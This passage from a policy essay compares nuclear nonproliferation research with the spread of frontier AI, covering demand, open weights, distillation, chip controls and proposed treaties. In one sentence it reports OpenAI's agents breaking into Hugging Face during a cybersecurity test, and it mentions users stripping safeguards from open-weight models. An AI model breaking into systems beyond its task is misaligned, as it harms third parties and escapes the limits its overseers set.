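Those four results include both supply and demand factors. Economic development mostly makes a bomb easier to build. Threats and guarantees change how much a government wants one, and dependence on trade raises the penalty for trying. The study supports both Solingen's theory about open economies and the security model, which helps explain why writers from rival schools cite it.

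Jo and Gartzke measured technical capacity in more detail. They gave each country one point for each of seven things: uranium, metalworking, chemical engineering, nitric acid production, electricity, nuclear engineers, and specialists in electronics and explosives. In their data, which run from the late 1930s to 2002, countries with higher scores were much more likely to start weapons programmes.

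Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, examined every country from 1939 onwards and separated the decision to start a programme from later decisions to speed it up. The factors with the greatest effect on starting were a nuclear-armed or nuclear-seeking rival, which is a demand factor, and experience with reactors, which is mostly a supply factor. Threats had much less effect on the pace of a programme once it existed. Governments were more likely to accelerate if their nuclear agencies were more independent, and less likely to if civilian control of the military was weaker.

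Koch's distinction shows why the choice of date matters. Pakistan started its programme in 1972, sped it up in 1975 and 1977, and produced highly enriched uranium only in 1983. A study that looks for a country's motives in the threats it faced the year it acquired the bomb may measure those threats a decade too late.

Effect sizes vary widely between studies. Kroenig found that industrial capacity had a large effect on acquiring a bomb, and Miller found the same for starting a programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that NPT membership had a large effect, while Jo and Gartzke found only a slight one. The studies disagree on whether security guarantees have a reliable effect.

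Comparing these effects doesn't show that industry matters most. Suppose 30 of 150 countries are industrial, and nine of those 30 build a bomb while none of the others do. The relative effect of industry on the chance of having a bomb is then infinite, but industry doesn't explain why the other 21 industrial countries abstained, and countries like these are the ones the forecasters of the 1960s got wrong.

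### Doubts about the data

Sagan thinks that political scientists have measured countries' ability to build nuclear weapons badly. He and Alexander Montgomery had already criticised the field's data in 2009. Jo and Gartzke count three years of running a research reactor as evidence that a country has nuclear engineers, and making cars and either radios or televisions as evidence that it has explosives experts. Neither shows whether the country can make fissile material. On their scale, Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Egypt scored higher than South Africa, which had already built six bombs.

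Supply explains more of the world's nuclear restraint than Hymans and others believed, because fewer countries could build a bomb than some counts suggest. Richard Stoll's dataset, which Sagan criticises, found 48 capable countries in 1992, but it assumed that any country could buy uranium. A stricter measure leaves far fewer capable countries, and so fewer cases where weak demand is the obvious reason for restraint. Even so, the Wohlstetter team's strict list had 24 countries on it, and only three of them have ever had the bomb.

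Sagan also reproduces a survey by an American government laboratory of countries that tried to make fissile material. Seven of the 18 countries interested in centrifuges managed to produce more than tiny amounts of enriched uranium, and they took 14 years on average. Thirteen of 19 succeeded with reprocessing, in about ten years. None of the 14 that looked into laser enrichment succeeded. These results show that making fissile material was a serious obstacle for countries that were trying, though the figures don't measure difficulty alone, because some countries gave up for political reasons and others wanted only reactor fuel.

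Later studies provide little independent evidence. Gartzke and Kroenig noted in their introduction to a 2014 collection of new research that most of the contributors used or improved upon the measures from the two standard datasets. If Singh and Way misjudged a country, several later papers may repeat the mistake. Forecasters have also tested their models against Singh and Way's categories, treating them as correct.

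Each mistake has a large effect because there are so few cases. Jo and Gartzke's 21 countries started 24 programmes, because India, Iran and Yugoslavia each started twice. Their capacity data contain 8,278 country-years, one for each country in each year, which is about 345 for every start. Reclassifying four programmes would change a sixth of the events the models are meant to explain.

A 2016 reanalysis tested 31 variables that earlier studies had called significant in three ways. It reran the statistics with many different combinations of the other variables to see whether each result survived. It also fitted a model to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. Finally, it combined many decision trees, each of which sorts countries by a series of yes-or-no questions, and measured how much each variable improved the predictions. Only a minority of the variables strongly explained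 the existing pattern, and even fewer helped to predict cases that the model had not seen.

This is a serious criticism, but it does not mean that threats or guarantees have no effect. New programmes are so rare that a model that always predicts "no new programme this year" will be right 99.7 per cent of the time, which makes prediction unusually hard. A real cause can also be hard to measure across 192 countries. Researchers can't explain the result by saying that the causes work only in combination, because decision trees can detect many combinations. More likely, there are too few programmes to learn from, and the data don't capture what leaders wanted, which matters most. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a review of this literature, finds serious gaps in knowledge about demand and no firm answer on how civilian nuclear power relates to the bomb.

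### Forecasts that changed what happened

Like Kennedy's warning, the Wohlstetter team's 1977 study may have helped prevent the spread it warned about. Sagan calls it a "self-denying prophecy" because it contributed to new American measures against proliferation.

McNamara hoped to prove his own table wrong. He told Kennedy that a partial test ban was necessary but not sufficient to keep the number of nuclear states small. He later told Congress that forcing countries to test underground would sharply increase the cost of a programme, which would raise C in the decision rule.

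American analysts were less confident. In April 1964 a joint intelligence committee judged that the cost of underground testing was unlikely to deter any government. According to Lavoy, the CIA expected the test ban to work as a political and psychological deterrent, but not on China, France or Israel. Apart from Egypt, these were the countries whose motives McNamara had rated highest. The ban would therefore have put the most pressure on governments that were already the least likely to build nuclear weapons.

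One way to test whether the forecast defeated itself is to look for policies that the warnings prompted and that affected the five countries for which McNamara's table was wrong. Japan is the best candidate, because President Johnson renewed the American guarantee to defend it. The proposed Atlantic nuclear force may have kept some West German politicians patient. Such a policy is much harder to identify for Canada or Italy. Sweden had begun to turn towards American reactor fuel before the warnings could have had much effect.

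The argument is stronger for the 1970s, when American officials found and stopped nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. But India's nuclear explosion had alarmed those officials three years before the Wohlstetter study appeared, so the study was at most one of several influences on them.

These policies also create a selection effect in the statistics, because American officials put the most pressure on allies that faced the gravest threats. South Korea and Taiwan appear in the data as severely threatened countries without a bomb, so threats look like a weaker cause of proliferation than they would if the United States had not pressured either country.

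### Causes that work together

Even with perfect data, we could not divide all the credit between supply and demand. Imagine 100 countries, of which 30 could build a bomb and 20 want one. If ability and desire are unrelated, six countries have both and build a bomb, and the other 94 do not.

Supply alone holds back 14 countries that want a bomb but could not build one, and lack of demand alone holds back 24 that could build one but do not want it. The other 56 neither want the bomb nor could build it, and both would have to change before they built one. It is therefore accurate to say either that inability explains 70 of the 94 cases or that lack of interest explains 80, depending on whether the 56 are counted under supply or demand.

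Supply and demand affect each other, and Sagan complains that sorting causes into one or the other has drawn attention away from this. One important effect is that delays in supply can reduce demand. Sweden lacked cheap plutonium, which gave its public and its officers time to lose interest in nuclear weapons. If the plutonium had been ready in 1957, the Social Democrats would have had to settle their argument over the bomb sooner and might have settled it differently.

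Supply can also work through penalties. Taiwan gave in because it depended on the United States and was closely watched. Its dependence would not have stopped a secret programme that went undetected, and detection would have achieved little against a country like North Korea, which had almost nothing left for the United States to take away.

Demand also affects supply, because suppliers can more easily keep export controls strict when only a few governments are trying to get round them. If thirty rich countries had wanted enrichment plants for weapons in the 1970s, some exporters would have found the business hard to refuse, and inspectors would have had far more places to watch. Part of the apparent success of export controls may therefore have come from the small number of determined buyers.

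### The 1985 intelligence judgement

The 1985 assessment was a memorandum by the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. It claimed that incentives to build nuclear weapons in the developing world had been weaker than once thought, and that costs had since risen while expected gains had fallen. If the first claim is right, the analysts had overestimated B from the start, and some of the feared proliferation was never likely. If the second is also right, C had grown and B had shrunk further, so policy may have worked. Lavoy gives two reasons for the change. Nuclear power had become less attractive, and the system of treaties and controls had become a strong force, especially because the United States and the Soviet Union were running it together.

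The memorandum is useful evidence because the agencies that wrote it had little reason to play down the danger. Only three years earlier, they had been much more pessimistic. By 1985 their analysts had also stopped worrying about rich industrial countries and saw the threat only in developing ones. This completely reversed the early lists, even though Canada, Italy and Sweden had become more able to build a bomb in the meantime.

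However, the analysts were describing incentives in general, and proliferation depends on the few governments that want the bomb very much, which can exist even when average demand is low. In 1985, South Africa already had a bomb, Pakistan was about two years away from one, and North Korea was building the reactor that would supply its first plutonium.

Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, counted three new nuclear states in the first decade after 1945, two in each of the next two decades, and one in each of the two after that. He argued that the technical obstacles had been falling throughout, so the slowdown must have come from governments' declining interest. He thought the difficulty of turning a prototype into a usable nuclear force had put many of them off.

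Kincade's inference is weaker than it looks, because the obstacles did not shrink for every state. Knowledge spread, but suppliers tightened their controls, and programmes that started after 1970 took much longer and failed more often than earlier ones. Kincade also took India and Pakistan as signs that the bomb was losing its appeal, since both had stopped short of deploying weapons, but both conducted nuclear tests three years after he wrote.

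### Weighing the two sides

How much supply and demand each explain depends on which countries are considered. The 1963 forecast was mostly about countries capable of building nuclear weapons, and it was wrong about Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Canada is the clearest case of weak demand. Italy, Japan and Sweden also fit, although the cost of plutonium played some part in Sweden.

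West Germany is the hardest to classify. American protection reduced its need for a bomb, but its leaders stayed interested, and they had reason to fear both American and Soviet reactions. If expected penalties were decisive in West Germany, weak demand was the main cause of restraint in four of the five cases. If Sweden's plutonium problem was also decisive, weak demand was the main cause in only three. A reasonable estimate is that weak demand accounts for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the restraint among the countries that Kennedy's officials worried about, and that technical obstacles and expected penalties account for most of the rest.

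A security guarantee counts here as a cause of weak demand when it makes a bomb less useful to the ally it protects. The United States therefore created much of the weak demand and had to maintain it with troops and promises. These allies' demand could grow again, and material barriers would do little to stop them if it did.

Supply explains more among the countries that started programmes. Jo and Gartzke's list includes eleven that have never had a bomb. Germany, Japan and Iraq lost wars before their scientists had finished, so slow technical progress mattered a great deal. American pressure ended the work in South Korea and Taiwan. Domestic politics was the main reason it ended in Argentina, Brazil, Romania and Sweden, though Argentina and Brazil may never have been trying to build a bomb. Yugoslavia stopped twice for reasons that are less clear, and Iran's case is unresolved. Libya, which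 is not on the list, failed largely because it could not use what it had bought.

For this second group, supply and penalties together probably mattered at least as much as a loss of interest. The estimate for the first group rests on only five countries, so reclassifying one moves it by twenty percentage points, and historians still disagree about West Germany.

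## Whether AI lacks the restraint that came from demand

If weak demand explains most of the restraint among the countries that worried Kennedy's officials, a technology that nearly everybody wants might spread much further than the bomb did. AI looks like such a technology. Like electricity, it is a general-purpose technology, useful across most of the economy. People who worry about its spread are mostly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, because these may be able to break into well-defended computer networks, for example.

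A developer makes an AI model by training it on large amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight".

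### An argument in four steps

The case for thinking that AI lacks a restraint the bomb had goes like this:

1. Most states that could build a nuclear weapon did without one mainly because they did not want it enough.
2. They did not want it enough because a bomb earns no money and serves few purposes.
3. AI earns money and serves many purposes, so firms and governments do want it.
4. Controls on the supply of AI must therefore carry a load that controls on nuclear supply never carried alone.

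Canada saw almost no benefit in a bomb, so a lower cost would not have persuaded it to build one. But a firm that expects an AI model to earn billions of dollars will build it unless the cost or penalty is larger than those earnings.

Commercial interests also work against restraint in AI. Solingen argues that exporters and bankers helped keep their governments from building nuclear weapons, but many of their counterparts in AI are investors in the technology.

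The fact that a bomb earns no money does not fully explain why demand was weak, because armies earn none either and almost every state has one. American protection also reduced demand for the bomb, so policy might reduce demand for AI too.

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* supports the first step, arguing that few states have nuclear weapons because many governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, come closest to addressing the steps about AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), though they write more about supply than demand. They think AI differs from nuclear technology in how general it is, how easy it is to restrict access to it, and how its value grows.

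They argue that AI has more general uses than nuclear fission. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is still the weapon. Most uses of AI are commercial, and even most military uses will probably be for tasks such as decision support. They accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but note that governments do not regulate physics doctorates as weapons, although a doctorate might help in the same way.

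Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. The closest thing is the advanced chip, which depends on a handful of firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, but smugglers have reportedly taken many such chips into China, and competitors may eventually make their own. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They therefore expect export controls on AI to only delay its spread.

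This part of their argument may give the nuclear controls too much credit. If Kemp is right that a modest team can build centrifuges unaided, the nuclear cartel did not fully control the bomb's ingredients either, yet few states built one. In that case, restraint is missing in AI more because governments want the technology than because it has no ingredient like plutonium.

They also argue that even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, where the benefit depends on how good the technology is and how well its owner uses it. A government can therefore gain from every improvement and has no obvious reason to stop wanting more.

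But the fact that AI's value comes in degrees can also weaken demand for frontier models. A firm without the best model can use the next best for most of its work, while a government without a bomb has no close substitute. Horowitz and Kahn say that states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips if freely available models are good enough for business and core military tasks. They conclude that this makes control harder, because a small group of frontier firms would no longer hold everything that matters. But it would also leave fewer buyers determined to break the controls on frontier AI.

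They accept that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make the value of AI all-or-nothing. Some narrower abilities may already be somewhat all-or-nothing, since a model either can or cannot find a way into a particular well-defended network.

### Where the comparison fits in the wider debate

Much of the research comparing AI with nuclear technology is about how to control the technology rather than who wants it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The four areas do not include why most governments never wanted the bomb. Several of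 the works propose controls on chips modeled on those for fissile material.

*Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, identifies the same gap in AI policy. Analysts have concentrated on export restrictions, licences and hardware controls, but where AI ends up also depends on what people and organisations choose to use. RAND says this demand side has had far less systematic study.

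Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is general-purpose, that software is hard to detect, and that private firms lead AI development. She replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different. It may supply concepts such as deterrence, or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. The differences can also make it useful, because they may show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

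The four-step argument is a comparison of that last type, so it does not fail merely because AI is unlike a bomb. It fails if weak demand mattered less than it seems in the nuclear case, or if demand for AI is not demand for what governments need to control.

### How much people want AI

Demand for AI in general is easy to document. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the chatbot made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has about 380 million users a month. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, or roughly one in eleven people alive.

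Businesses also took up AI quickly. In a McKinsey survey, 78 per cent of organisations said they used AI in at least one part of their work in 2024, up from 55 per cent the year before. An organisation could be counted while using AI very little, so the increase is more informative than the level.

Revenue is a stricter test of demand, because paying customers must value the product. 80,000 Hours says the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of the Chinese developers give away their best models, which have become popular even in the United States, so their revenue understates how many people want their models.

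Investors are betting that demand will keep growing. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly 300 times the CIA analysts' 1963 estimate of the cost of a first nuclear explosion. The companies may spend less than they announced, but no company ever offered even the smaller sum to build a bomb in the hope of a profit.

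Governments want AI too. In 2024 India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, much of it for computing power that Indian researchers and start-ups could use. In February 2025 the European Commission said it aimed to raise €200 billion for AI investment, most of it private. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

Governments decided whether to build the bomb, but company executives decide which AI models to train and whether to publish them, and millions of customers decide which to use. A government that wanted to limit AI would have to persuade its own firms before it could promise restraint to other governments.

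Firms may also become hard for governments to restrain. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) warn that one dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the American government's power to protect national security. A market with many providers makes it harder to control access to powerful AI or agree on safe practices. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest changing market incentives so that firms bear more of the costs of unsafe AI, since fixed rules are unlikely to keep up with the technology.

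### Falling costs and a growing group of buyers

Strong demand matters more as a technology gets cheaper. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models each actor as comparing the value of an AI ability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has demonstrated an ability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors find the ability worth acquiring.

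A control regime will tolerate some of these actors and try to stop the others. As the group grows, the regime must stop more of them, even if its policy stays the same. The regime breaks down if enforcement requires more than its members can sustain.

An example with invented numbers shows why the pattern of demand matters. Suppose there are 100 actors and two technologies. Ninety actors see no value in the first technology, and the other ten value it at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. All 100 actors see some value in the second, from 1 for the least interested to 100 for the most interested. The authorities accept five actors having each technology and can stop 20 more.

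| Cost of acquiring it | Actors who want the first technology at that cost | Actors the authorities must stop | Actors who want the second technology at that cost | Actors the authorities must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 6 | 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 90 |

The controls on the first technology never fail, however cheap it becomes, because only ten actors would ever want it. The controls on the second fail once its cost drops below 75. The two technologies are equally easy to make at every stage, so the difference comes entirely from demand.

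In the same example, if export controls double the cost of the second technology from 45 to 90, the number of actors who want it at that price drops from 55 to 10, and the authorities can cope again. Doubling the cost from 5 to 10 reduces the number only from 95 to 90. Sytsma makes the same point when he says such tools affect actors near the margin. If the cost halves every year, doubling it delays the spread of the technology by one year.

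Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by the steps of his model rather than his own list, the conditions seem to be that the cost keeps falling, that many more actors want the ability than the regime will tolerate, and that enforcement outgrows what the regime can sustain. Governments can do little about the falling cost, but they can influence how many actors want the ability at a given time, for example by raising its price. They can also invest in enforcement methods that do not become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. In the invented example, authorities able to stop 60 actors instead of 20 could hold out until the cost fell to 35.

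This framework is not a forecast, because its result depends heavily on how much real governments and criminal groups value a dangerous ability, which it does not establish. The second technology in the table would be a fair picture of AI in general, but it is much less clear that it fits AI's most dangerous abilities.

### Wanting AI and wanting dangerous AI

Nuclear technology was also in wide demand, but most of the countries that wanted it did not want a weapon. If AI in general is comparable to nuclear technology in general, and only AI's most dangerous abilities are comparable to the bomb, then having hundreds of millions of chatbot users is no more alarming than having many countries with research reactors.

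The distinction requires a way to tell a dangerous ability from a merely impressive one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* proposes that an ability is dangerous when it substantially weakens something that was preventing a plausible kind of harm. The test is how much closer the ability brings a particular actor to a particular harmful result. AI can give sophisticated advice about laboratory work, for example, but a person who wants to spread a disease still needs biological materials and has to do the experiments.

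By this standard, most customers have no use for the abilities that make an AI model dangerous. A bank that wants to process loan applications gains nothing from a model's ability to help design a pathogen. Demand for that ability comes from a few governments, terrorists and criminals, a group closer to the small set of buyers Khan found for centrifuges.

A model that is good at useful work may also have dangerous abilities. Programmers want a model that can find flaws in their software so they can fix them, but an attacker can use the same model to find flaws to exploit. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours calls the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. A year before, Horowitz and Kahn had written that it was still uncertain whether AI would give unskilled people dangerous knowledge. Mythos makes their comparison with physics doctorates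 less reassuring for computer security, though it does not settle the question for biological weapons.

Useful and dangerous nuclear products were easier to separate than those of AI, because a power station on its own cannot supply a bomb. A highly capable AI model is more like an enrichment plant, which can supply either a power station or a bomb. Governments found enrichment hard to manage even though few countries wanted it, and far more people want capable AI.

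A state that buys or builds such a model for its economy acquires the means to do harm even if it intends none. It may later find a use for them, as Fuhrmann argued of countries that received civilian nuclear help.

A few actors want the most advanced AI available. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". For someone who thinks this way, a slightly older model is a poor substitute, and a model's ability to attack computer networks may be part of its appeal. Fear can moderate this demand. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which models a race to build AI with broadly human abilities, finds that a state is partly deterred if it expects to suffer from any catastrophe it causes, but not if its main aim is to build such AI before its rival does.

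The actors best able to build frontier AI are therefore also among those who want it most. This was not true of the bomb, which Canada could have built quickly but hardly wanted. The nearest equivalent to Canada in AI might be Apple, which has the money to compete at the frontier. But Apple still wanted frontier AI, and announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's.

### Renting access

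Most firms and governments can make the same choice as Apple. They can use a frontier model over the internet without training it or having a copy of its weights. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Very few organizations could therefore own frontier AI, even if everyone wants AI.

This works roughly like a security guarantee. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is worth 60 to a government, which can either rent access for 10 or build its own model for 45. It gains 50 by renting and 15 by building, so it rents. But if it has to pay in advance and thinks there is a two-in-three chance of losing access, the expected gain from renting falls to 10, and it does better to build. The government still values AI as much as before, but it no longer trusts the supplier, much as Park Chung Hee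 stopped trusting the United States.

Something like this happened on 12 June 2026, when the American government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI in the grip of state control?*, an opinion article in India's Mint, said the restrictions applied even to foreign researchers at American laboratories. It concluded that the United States had begun to treat AI models themselves as strategic assets.

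The government later reversed the decision, but an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair. Several companies responded by advertising ways for customers to keep control of their own technology. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

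The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that blocking foreign customers will send their demand to competitors instead of ending it. This is an opinion article in favour of American exports, but the mechanism is plausible. The article also cites reports that the Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to its best models. If both leading suppliers become unreliable, other governments will have more reason to want a model that no supplier can switch off.

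RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* formally models this choice between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot. A policy that changes their relative cost may steer users towards the monitored channel, make little difference, or backfire. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitored service costs a firm 10 and running a downloaded model costs it 15. A rule that adds 8 to the cost of the monitored service will drive the firm to the downloaded model, where nobody can see what the firm does. If the downloaded model cost 25, the same rule would not make the firm switch. A restriction that works when there is no good substitute can therefore fail a year later if the substitute has become cheaper.

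Supply still restrains most governments that want to train their own frontier AI, however strong their demand. Matan Chorev, who oversees research on global risks at RAND, said in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that no emerging power has the chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy that frontier development requires. He expects the gap between these countries and the great powers to grow. These governments are more like Egypt in the 1960s, which wanted nuclear weapons but could not build them, than Canada, which could have built them but chose not to.

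States also sometimes refuse AI technology they could buy. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them. Chinese developers are short of chips, so the government's motive was probably to protect the market for domestic chips and avoid relying on a supplier that the United States could cut off.

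The Chinese government's reluctance is evidence that demand for a particular product can be weak for political reasons, but it is poor evidence of weak demand for AI. China turned down a supplier while continuing to develop AI, whereas Sweden gave up the bomb itself. The effect might be similar in the short run, because a country that refuses the best chips will train its models more slowly. In the long run, the refusal could leave China with a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. The American Conservative reports that a Chinese model released in June, which may match Mythos on cybersecurity, was trained on Chinese-made chips.

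### Copies that nobody can recall

Renting access to frontier AI limits its spread only while owners keep the weights private, and many do not. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. According to 80,000 Hours, those models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

Nasser could not get a finished bomb from anyone, but a government that cannot train a frontier model today can download one about half a year old without asking anybody. Publishing weights therefore removes much of the supply barrier that Chorev describes, except for those who need the latest model. Hatz notes that one of the main works on controlling chips concedes that this risk, which could undermine hardware controls, has no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

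Ukraine and South Africa could give up their nuclear weapons, but nobody can recall a published AI model. A developer that later learns its model has a dangerous ability can remove the file from its own website but not the copies other people have made. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

Nobody published a bomb design to win customers, but AI developers often have a commercial reason to spread what they make, as Horowitz and Kahn point out. Strong demand from users therefore encourages them to supply more. But a small number of firms still decide whether to publish, and the Chinese limits under discussion would presumably restrict that choice. Even if governments could not reduce world demand for AI, they might still stop the publication of the few most capable models.

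A developer that rents access to a more capable model can also copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its outputs, a process called distillation. An ally under American nuclear protection had no such way to copy a warhead. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they made distillation more expensive or its results worse.

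*Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* models the release of open weights and finds that withholding them mainly holds back actors who have no good substitute, because those with money or connections get a similar ability elsewhere. Publication narrows the gap between the two groups, but it can still increase the total danger, because attackers and defenders all become more capable. The outcome depends on how well attackers can turn the ability into harm and how well defenders can turn it into protection, both of which take computing power, data and skilled people.

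The paper compares this with the cheap drones in the war in Ukraine, which show that giving everyone the same technology does not make them equally safe. The drones gave one side an advantage at first, but once both sides had them, defenders had to spend heavily to stop inexpensive attacks.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that permanently denying people dangerous AI abilities is the wrong aim, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly. She prefers to use "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability, to repair vulnerable software, for example, or prepare defences against new diseases. She also thinks that trying to keep the ability out of everyone's hands for good would require more authoritarian control.

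Toner accepts much of the four-step argument, since she assumes that controls on supply will eventually fail, but she rejects the idea that everything therefore depends on them. If the gap between the most advanced American models and published Chinese ones remains around six months, however, the buffer is short, because hospitals and water companies often take longer than that to replace old software.

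Sytsma would also use the time to protect the specific inputs needed to turn an AI ability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models become common. For biological weapons, protecting inputs has some of the advantages that controls on fissile material had. Few people have a legitimate need for dangerous pathogens, so suppliers have few customers to check and lose little by turning away a suspicious one. By contrast, someone planning a cyberattack may need little more than the model and a computer, which many people want.

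## What could reduce demand for the most dangerous AI

Fixing software flaws and guarding pathogens limit the harm people can do once they have a dangerous model. Governments kept nuclear weapons rare partly by making them less attractive to build, through security guarantees, the NPT, threatened penalties and norms. Each of these has a possible counterpart for frontier AI.

However, the AI counterparts of these restraints would have to work on the leading developers, who are the most likely to build something dangerous. Persuading Brazil or Poland not to train a frontier model would not slow down OpenAI, Google or their Chinese competitors. The nuclear restraints mostly affected states without the bomb, and did much less to limit the states that already had it. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, notes in Asterisk that the United States and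 the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

### Assured access and protection

Renting a frontier model already works rather like a security guarantee, as long as the customer trusts the supplier. A supplier could come closer to a real guarantee by promising an ally lasting access to its best models and help defending against hostile ones.

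The American government and the companies would have to promise access together, because either can cut it off. The restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that a company's promise alone is not enough. The government could make the promise more believable by agreeing to give long notice before ending access, or by allowing data centres on the ally's territory that would keep running during a dispute. It could also leave a sealed copy of a model's weights there, much as it stationed warheads in allied countries. But an ally that opened the sealed copy could duplicate it at once, so the United States could not then withdraw the weights as it could its warheads.

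Recent American policy has made access less certain. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, its new rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. A Brazilian company therefore needs a licence to import the chips for its own data centre, while an American company can build one in Brazil without a licence. This keeps Brazil renting computing power, as a guarantee of access is meant to, but it also shows the Brazilian government how quickly the terms can change.

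Assured access to AI is easier to provide than nuclear protection was. The United States had to keep troops abroad and accept some risk of nuclear war to protect its allies, whereas AI companies earn money from every ally that pays to use their models.

Protection against hostile AI is harder to promise than protection against nuclear attack. A nuclear guarantee works by threatening an attacker with retaliation, so the protector must know who attacked. An AI-assisted cyberattack may come from criminals whom nobody can identify, or from software that nobody ordered to attack, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Threatening retaliation would deter neither kind of attack. The protector would have to help its ally defend itself, for example by letting the ally's hospitals and power companies use the newest models to find flaws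 in their software before attackers do.

Guarantees also cannot restrain the United States or China, since neither would accept the other as its protector.

### What the proposed agreements offer

Several proposals for AI imitate the NPT's bargain, usually with advanced chips instead of peaceful nuclear technology as the reward.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Hatz summarises the paper as a proposal for a group of states that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from states outside the group. But Atoms for Peace also spread the skills and equipment for making bombs, and a group that shared chips could repeat that mistake. Sharing the use of finished models would carry less risk, but it would leave the poorer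 members dependent on the richer ones. Hatz reports that critics already expect such groups to deepen inequality between states, as they say the nuclear regime did.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set and monitor safeguards, promote research and share benefits. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that complied with the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Governments could similarly bar a developer from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run unless it accepted oversight. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip its own identity number, followed by records of who held each chip and random audits.

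Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Controlling AI through chips depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that.

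This is a good offer for a country with no frontier developer, which would give up little revenue and gain chips that its companies want now. But the reward works only if it depends on good behaviour, and the American rule of November 2026 exempts companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of how safely they operate.

Belfield's agreement would let the leading companies keep training larger models under supervision, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop them from doing so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition whose members may not build such AI.

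Nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, so the draft limits training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already public, had used about four times the upper limit. The draft would let people keep using existing models.

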